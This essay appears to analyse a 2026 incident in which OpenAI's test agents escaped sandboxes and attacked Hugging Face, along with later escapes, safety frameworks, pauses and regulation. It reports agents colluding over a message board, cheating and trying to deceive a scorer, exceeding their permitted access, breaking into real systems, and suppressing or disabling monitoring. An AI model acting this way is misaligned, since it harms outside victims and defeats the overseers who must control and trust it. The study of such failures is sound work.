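The decision on June 27 to let the test continue looks worst. The on-call staff knew then, two weeks before the break-in, that agents were using the server as a message board and to move around the network. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. The staff may have thought the test was working as intended, since an alert about hacking is less surprising when it comes from a hacking test.

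The response in early July was better. Staff removed the shared password, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the server's developer. But this closed only one route, and within a day of the restart, agents had found another way to the internet. Staff seem to have treated the takeover as a broken server with a security flaw. If they had described it as agents helping each other to get out of a sandbox, they probably would not have thought one repair was enough. Tinsley and colleagues found a similar framing effect in their experiments on near misses.

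OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

OpenAI's records contained other warning signs that nobody had read. When the company later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, it found that agents had increasingly probed the computers around them and shared data with each other. In some cases, cheating had earned them a reward, so the training reinforced it. OpenAI already had software that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because the company has improved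 its monitoring since the attack, knowing what these agents did.

### Inside the attack

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

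Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

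The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used accounts and systems belonging to customers of two other companies. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One stopped for this reason, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't."

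Earlier tests in which 1,000 agents each behaved well alone are decent evidence about the next agent that works alone, but they don't show what any of those agents would do after finding hundreds of others already cheating. Agents working together also aren't independent trials, because one agent's discovery can change what all the others do.

### Was this normalization of deviance?

Some of it fits Vaughan's idea, in that staff knew about an anomaly, nothing terrible had happened yet, and the work continued. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a server and restarted its hacking tests within two days.

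But unlike NASA with its O-rings, OpenAI did not raise the amount of damage it would accept. Isolation remained the rule, and staff tried to restore it once they understood that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention anyone citing the earlier quiet weeks as a reason to continue, or managers overruling someone who objected.

Poor information flow explains more of why warnings were passed over. OpenAI writes that when staff dealt with the July outage, neither the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet an internal team had seen such messages in May, and on-call staff had identified the board in June. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy.

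It doesn't fully explain June 27, because the on-call staff did know about the message board. They may have seen agents misuse the server before and come to think of it as ordinary, which would make this a small case of normalization of deviance. Or the misuse may have been new to them and they misjudged it, which would be a more common kind of mistake. OpenAI's account is compatible with both explanations.

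OpenAI had also failed to strengthen its precautions as its models improved. It had concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and on models its own staff used, which it considered the riskiest work, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Those priorities were sensible while models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox.

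OpenAI had some evidence that its long-running model could get out of a sandbox. In another internal test, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the test's instructions said to submit them to a public GitHub page. The model followed the test's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to do so. OpenAI described this case in the week it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By then the model had already been suspended and returned to limited use, so the company had probably learned of the case before the break-in. It took this warning seriously, which makes general complacency a less likely explanation for its slow response to the message board.

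OpenAI put more capable and persistent models behind barriers that suited weaker ones. Its account doesn't show that it dropped or loosened any precaution, as erosion of caution would require, but the danger to outsiders still grew. Danger that grows this way is in one respect harder to prevent than erosion, because nobody has to make a decision that a colleague could question. Nakano and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2021, when they called for a rising burden of proof.

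OpenAI has since introduced new rules under which it expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The June 27 test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, but under the new rules that uncertainty would itself be a reason to stop.

### What the outside investigators could check

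The investigators' findings about the attack are fairly trustworthy. They spent six days at OpenAI, read the agents' messages and had access to about 1,300 full transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

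OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it tried not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

The investigators can't determine whether OpenAI ignored warnings, because they concentrated on July 7 to 13, and the company's response and the incidents during training were outside their scope. Accounts of what people at OpenAI knew in May and June therefore come from the company itself, which has legal and commercial reasons to word them carefully. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve documents. These inquiries might reveal why the on-call staff let the test continue.

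The researchers who investigated the breach also think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of them, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

### Tests that were online by mistake, or on purpose

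OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs (quoted in Willison, 2026), or about one run in 23,500. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic's record seemed clean until July only because the company hadn't looked closely enough.

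These agents were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, not because they had broken out. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had some reason to think their targets were fictional. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had no such reason. In one case, a model that couldn't find its fictional target scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into a company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). During part of its run, it recognised that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

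A similar mistake involved OpenAI's models at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular had told the models they were offline when they weren't. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other companies' models in the same environment.

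The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. The test started on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The institute told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. It later counted 19 events outside the permitted area. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the others involved another laboratory's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the test.

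The institute knowingly traded safety for realism, and it did so after a very public warning. In its defence, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour, whereas OpenAI had taken more than a week to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The outcome might have been better still if the institute had told the agents what they could use the internet for.

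Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists Google among companies with reported cases of AI misbehaviour.

In September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some had found access keys for Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

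OpenAI's agents have also used a German wiki to pass messages to each other. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* concludes that businesses can't treat supposedly read-only access as a complete barrier. Such limits had been a large part of OpenAI's case for WebGPT in 2021. By late October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

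### How much do the tests tell us about ordinary use?

Most of these incidents happened during training or testing, often with safeguards switched off, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents cause harm for ordinary customers. A customer's agent rarely works on an impossible hacking task alongside thousands of other agents with the same problem.

OpenAI has tried to measure how much its usual safeguards would have helped. In ExploitGym tests after the incident, ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. A separate automated reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI re-examined. These are the company's own preliminary results. Taken at face value, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven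 attacking agents instead of 700, and so few might never have organised an attack on this scale.

The incidents were still real safety failures, even though they happened during testing. The victims were real companies that had no part in the tests. A developer that switches off other safeguards is relying on the sandbox, and here the sandbox failed. That reliance becomes harder to avoid as models grow more capable, because a developer has to test a model's most dangerous abilities before it knows which safeguards the model needs.

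As with METR's list of incidents, the number of known cases also depends on who checked and what they chose to publish.

### The incident of September 20

OpenAI spent August strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring. On September 20 an agent got out again.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes a training task in which the agent had to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried other search engines, which the sandbox blocked. It then found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and used that gap to question an outside chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet*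 (2026), the agent never identified the author and asked for more information.

For this training, OpenAI had written a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The company said afterwards, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to gain access.

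The monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were confused about whether to stop the run themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff broke it within weeks of its introduction.

This incident was far less serious than the July breach, as OpenAI said. The agent asked a chatbot some questions and did not break into anything. But it is good evidence about the new safeguards because it was the first such incident since OpenAI introduced them. Detection took minutes instead of days, though the decision to stop was still slow. The agent also behaved this way even though, according to OpenAI, training had been correctly penalising the behaviour.

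OpenAI had recent proof that its agents could escape and had worked hard to prevent it, but it relied on an assumption about isolation that turned out to be false. This could happen without anyone becoming complacent. Writing down assumptions in a safety case can make them easier to spot, but someone still has to test them.

### Which access the companies withdrew

After these incidents, OpenAI cut back its agents' access in stages:

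| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes at first, and later removes the package server from them |
| August | High-risk research loses live internet access and can use only stored pages; other research can fetch live pages with case-by-case approval |
| September | OpenAI adds two further blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent of September 20, and limits address lookups to an approved list |
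| October | OpenAI resumes training its most advanced models, without live internet access |

In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and it later paused training twice. Anthropic also ended live internet access in all its internal tests, shortly before OpenAI announced its October policy, according to Ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*. Anthropic had found more cases of misbehaviour, whose effects it described as minimal. In one, when a scientific tool Claude was using on a university's website returned an error, Claude exploited a flaw in the site and did the calculation on the university's server.

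OpenAI's agents now practise on a large searchable collection of saved pages, which the company calls an "offline world", instead of the live web. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most testing. If so, the company could probably have done without much of that access earlier, although it first had to build a good enough substitute.

The sandboxes are still not fully cut off, because OpenAI needs some connections to run and monitor the work. OpenAI had its own agents attack the services that remained connected. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in "almost every one". The researchers had given them code and hints, so this doesn't show that an agent in training would have found the same flaws. METR and Redwood announced on October 23 that they had found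 several more. OpenAI has patched software and tightened its network restrictions. It thinks its protections are now good enough for training to continue, but accepts that future models may find other gaps.

The restrictions apply to training and testing, and customers' agents can still browse the web. The public versions have safeguards that OpenAI had switched off in its hacking tests, which partly justifies the difference. But the company has been most cautious where it had incidents and where caution doesn't take a feature away from customers.

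OpenAI plans to keep its training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what safeguards would be enough. A year of offline training without an escape would be some evidence that the sandbox works, but much weaker evidence about how agents would behave with a live connection.

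## Do commitments made in advance keep precautions in place?

OpenAI will have to judge whether its new safeguards are good enough while knowing that live internet access would speed up its research. A company can guard against this sort of pressure by deciding beforehand how much risk it will accept. Many large developers have tried to do this by publishing safety frameworks. These rules have sometimes delayed a model, but companies have also rewritten them when following them looked too burdensome.

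### Why a rule might hold

People who write a rule before they have a product to release don't know which launch it will delay, so they have less reason to make it lenient. The rule can also settle in advance who has to prove what. Before the Challenger launch, a fixed minimum temperature would have made the uncertainty about the seals a reason to wait. (NASA did have rules about the seals, but Mulloy's six waivers show how easily managers could set them aside.)

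A public commitment might also make competitors more careful. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include commitments, but adding one is easy. In the model, two rival teams that value only their own success would each choose a safety level of 1/2. Suppose one team binds itself to complete safety and the other knows this. If the other team chooses safety *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. It can be more careful because its opponent is no longer giving up safety to get ahead.

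| | First team's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster | First team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| First team keeps its promise | 1.00 | 0.82 | 12% | 0.33 |
| First team secretly breaks it | 0.70 | 0.82 | 26% | 0.43 |

The first team does better by promising than by racing, but it does best by promising and then breaking its promise, so the promise works only if it is hard to break. It also works much less well against several rivals. If one of five bitter rivals commits to complete safety, the other four still race each other, so the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%, and the careful team almost never wins.

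Safety frameworks are easy to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, and all twelve include provisions for updates. These provisions are sensible, because a rule written in 2023 may not suit the systems of 2026, but they also let a company rewrite its own promises.

### Rules that companies loosened

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decides whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline makes this rule harder to loosen gradually, because each release can't make the next one look harmless. That did happen when open-weight models were compared with each other.

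A section on marginal risk partly undoes this. When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that its own precautions can prevent less harm once a similar system is available without them.

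These conditions are fairly strict, but a rival's reckless release is evidence that the world has become more dangerous. If OpenAI loosened a safeguard in response, it would be accepting a risk it had previously thought too high. And its safeguards would only have to be better than those of a company that had already acted recklessly.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, after previously allowing months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The framework similarly says that OpenAI was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Automation can fit as many tests into fewer days, but people still need time to think of tests that nobody has planned. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were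 discovered only two months into testing.

Anthropic made the clearest promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which committed it to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a conditional one. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

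The race model gives this argument some support. A promise by one of many rivals changes little, and Anthropic has several rivals. But a promise seems to matter more in the model when only one rival is close, and under its new rule, Anthropic would keep going in that case. It would pause when far ahead, which is when it would lose least by pausing.

The companies mostly justified these changes by citing competitors and speed, and none cited a good safety record. OpenAI warns in its framework against relying on such a record, because a new kind of danger may call for strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The companies therefore seem more likely to have knowingly accepted greater risk than to have been overconfident about safety.

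### From selected users to everyone

Withholding a closed model is a different kind of precaution, since the developer can later release the model to more people and still withdraw it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In June it published a safety report covering both Claude Fable 5, which it released much more widely, and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged the model to be below its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. So the wider release must have depended on the safeguards around Anthropic's models rather than on the models having become harmless.

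OpenAI had already written a rule for its case. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can break into many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached that level before OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, the company had to "halt further development".

| 2026 | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical, and paused internal work that lacked stronger controls |
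| August 18 | Let some training and testing continue under its strictest security rules, while much other work remained paused |
| September 1 | Designated the model Critical |
| September 3 | Began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI limited these abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI also began monitoring all internal use of Astra that involved tools, whereas its earlier rules had covered only training and testing.

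The rule led OpenAI to stop a good deal of work on a valuable model and add safeguards before releasing it. But the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified a standard, which it wrote itself. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after suspecting that it was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework on the same day it described the pause. The new framework may be better, since the old one concentrated on what people could do with a released model and the July breach happened during a test. However, the rule that covered Astra may not cover the next model in the same form.

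On November 5, nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. If it gives more people the abilities that OpenAI had held back, what the company learned in those nine weeks matters most. A period without incidents among selected testers is weak evidence about misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to hack into a hospital. A group of 200 vetted security experts probably includes nobody like that, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what the public would do. It is better evidence about accidents, which can happen to careful users too.

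### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI stopped or delayed work four times in the three months after the Hugging Face breach.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by August 18 | Strengthened sandboxes and extended monitoring |
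| Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Had agents attack the sandboxes, and repaired the flaws they found |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still withheld on November 18 | Planned to train future models from the same base |

The first pause is the best candidate for a commitment that worked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the breach and the finding about Astra came less than three weeks apart, and outsiders cannot tell whether the written rule would have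 been enough without the embarrassment of the breach.

OpenAI paused training in September after an agent escaped. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but didn't say what would make it confident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company's attacking agents reached the live internet, but that OpenAI found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That result is meaningful, but the standard is lower than finding no route at all, and OpenAI chose it after the pause had begun.

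OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as fairly ordinary, saying users wouldn't have liked the model. If so, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it, and the case shows little about what the company would do when the two conflict. OpenAI also lost little by the delay, because the previous Astra was less than a month old.

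Anthropic also paused, although it had dropped its pledge to do so. Besides halting its hacking tests in July, it suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. A company that did have a firm pledge stopped mainly after something had gone wrong. The pauses of 2026 are therefore better evidence that incidents can restore caution than that written rules preserve it.

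Problems continued after OpenAI resumed training. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the company reported in early October that agents used by its own staff had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and even disable monitoring. This matters because OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch what its other safeguards miss, and it gives models used by staff broader access than models in training, including to its code and internal messages. In mid-November, OpenAI was still training without live internet access.

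### Remedies, and the failures they address

Barkett and colleagues want developers to produce new evidence for each generation of models, because a lack of past incidents is a poor reason to trust a stronger model. They would treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar procedure, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to customers. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. This would address the problem behind the July breach, where stronger models worked behind barriers meant for weaker ones. But OpenAI still decides what counts as passing, and its post says only that its safety committees "may" review the result.

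Production pressure calls for a different remedy, which is to give the power to stop a release to someone who doesn't answer to the people trying to ship it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders can reject them. Its September 2026 guidelines go further for training runs. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist all review each run, and any one of them can veto it.

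A veto makes a large difference if the reviewers think independently. If each of the three has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, a majority vote stops the run half the time, while a single veto stops it 87.5% of the time. The advantage disappears if all three miss the same things, which is more likely when they work for the same company and want the same model to succeed. Two of the three also have research to deliver. The head of safety is the most likely to object for safety reasons, so it matters who that person reports to and what staff they have. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

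Authority is of little use if nobody can exercise it quickly. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that checks whether each research job is still allowed to run. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that it refuses all requests if it fails. Control Room fixes the automatic shutdown that failed on September 20. But the 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop, and on September 20 staff were also confused about whether to stop. The September guidelines would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. That wouldn't have helped on September 20 either, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes.

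Outside evaluators are the usual remedy for a company that marks its own work. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
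- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of finished models.
- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Evaluators working under agreements with OpenAI can see unreleased models, training data and source code, far more than testers of a public product can. The case for this access is quite strong, since METR and Redwood found several new flaws in OpenAI's systems after the company had already searched hard for flaws itself. The arrangement still falls short of what Barkett and colleagues recommend, because they want evaluators who don't depend on the developer for cooperation or funding. OpenAI can end an agreement, and an evaluator that wants another one has a reason to be tactful.

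Near misses and withheld information are both reasons to set up incident reporting. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying American aviation, where pilots and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The scheme collects many more near misses than accident investigators would see. A similar scheme for AI would improve the lists of agent incidents, which currently reflect each company's openness as much as its models' behavior. However, learning from incidents can conflict with holding companies accountable for them. OpenAI has disclosed a great deal about its failures since July, and California is now suing it over them. The company complains that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has found. California may well be right to sue, but the suit could lead other companies to look less closely at their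 own logs.

The last remedy, the safety case, helps with hidden assumptions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties each case to a particular kind of deployment, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument must be defensible. For a sandbox, the top claim might be that an agent can't harm outsiders. That depends on two further claims, each needing its own evidence: that the agent can't reach the internet, and that monitors would catch it if it did. OpenAI's safety case included both claims on September 20, but the agent could reach the internet.

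OpenAI responded by requiring more scrutiny of the argument. Someone from another team must now write a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. If a new flaw undermines the argument, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies on it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as still an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, although a company has most to gain from a lenient argument when it is widening access.

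Control Room requires every research job that involves agents to have an approved safety case. If staff approve dozens a week and nearly all are fine, they may start skimming them, as people do with permission prompts. Barkett and colleagues warn that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift toward unsafe practice. OpenAI could test for this, as Anthropic tested its human reviewers, by adding a flawed case to the ones awaiting approval and seeing who notices.

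None of this removes the pressure from competitors. The race model suggests that companies need to make commitments together to do that. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. In a proposal reported on December 1, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques grows.

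That last condition could reproduce the old problem if confidence comes from a few years without incident. OpenAI suggests judging the first limit by whether people can still monitor the models, a better criterion because it can be tested directly. Measuring capability is harder. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the figures it has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

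### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers the developers of the largest models and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, though they don't have to involve any. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does not prevent a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did the month after the law took effect, but only requires it to explain the change.

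The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But it defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, a company might not have to report an event like the Hugging Face breach, and the law is most likely to leave out the near misses that people could learn the most from.

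New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires more evidence. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, including by attacking them, reduce any serious risks they find, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

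None of these three laws requires a safety case before a training run, or gives anyone at the company the power to order a halt that its leaders can't override. The laws apply mainly to released models, although they cover some risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws on such laws, covers internal models only in some cases, to address the risk that those models get around oversight.

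General law may be stricter. In California's suit of November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law to ask a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question. He alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive. If he wins on that point, a state could enforce a published commitment even if the company had called it voluntary. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

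## Was the pattern predictable, and does it support predictions now?

A good explanation of why companies loosen precautions should have allowed someone to predict the loosening, and several people do seem to have predicted it. But anyone who searches enough old warnings will find one that resembles the present, so a prediction should count only if it was dated, specific and could have turned out wrong. "A leading company will let its chatbot open web pages by the end of 2023" would have met that standard, but "AI companies will get careless" would not, because nothing could refute it.

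A forecaster can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose two people each see a 90% chance that companies will connect their models to the internet, one because she thinks the companies are complacent and the other because he thinks customers want current news. If the companies go ahead, nobody can tell from the outcome which forecaster understands them better.

### The AI-box debate

Around 2010, people worried about advanced AI argued with sceptics about whether developers could keep it in a "box", cut off from everything except a few careful human gatekeepers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, recall the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to their 2025 book. They write that the sceptics said nobody would be dumb enough to give a powerful AI much freedom.

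Yudkowsky and Soares describe two replies from that time. One was that a perfect box makes the AI useless. A developer could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete, but then the AI couldn't cure cancer either. The other was that any way for the AI to be useful is also a way for it to do harm. Suppose the AI is allowed to talk only to one person, Alice, who builds the technology it designs. If Alice doesn't fully understand what she is building, the AI can act on the world through her.

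Yudkowsky also once played the AI in a private chat and won $20 by persuading the person playing the gatekeeper to let him out. This is weak evidence about what a trained gatekeeper would do with much more at stake.

The sceptics' prediction looks wrong. Developers connected their models to the internet and let them run commands, usually as soon as the models could do so reasonably well. The sceptics could reply that they meant dangerous AI, and that OpenAI considered WebGPT far too weak to be dangerous when it gave the model a browser in 2021. But Anthropic continued to let its models run commands even after deciding that they needed its stricter Level 3 safeguards.

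Yudkowsky and Soares predicted the cause better than the outcome. By their own account, they used to argue that confining AI to a box wouldn't work, and only later that developers wouldn't bother to build one. But they were right that people who build AI want it to affect the world, and this explains most of the access that developers have since granted. The explanation doesn't depend on a good safety record having reassured anyone.

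In their 2025 text, Yudkowsky and Soares also pointed out, more specifically, that companies train AIs on computers connected to the internet and that the limits companies put on the code AIs can run "are regularly broken". OpenAI's agents got to Hugging Face the next year through a weakness of this kind. The observation was good, but Yudkowsky and Soares named no date or company, so it only partly meets the standard.

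### Karnofsky's story

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a story about how companies could stumble into an AI catastrophe. It is probably the clearest early description of a good record making developers careless:

1. Companies use weak AIs for jobs such as customer service. The AIs sometimes behave badly, so the companies train them to behave better. This works as far as anyone can tell, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety.
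2. Stronger AIs do research and manage money. Some fake their data or steal by exploiting security flaws, and companies again train them until such incidents become rare.
3. The training has partly taught the AIs to avoid getting caught.
4. A worried employee points this out. A colleague replies that "we have actual data on safety" and shows a chart on which incidents fall as the AIs become more powerful. The colleague adds that if their company stops, a less careful one will go ahead.
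5. Companies deploy the AIs almost everywhere, and the AIs eventually take control.

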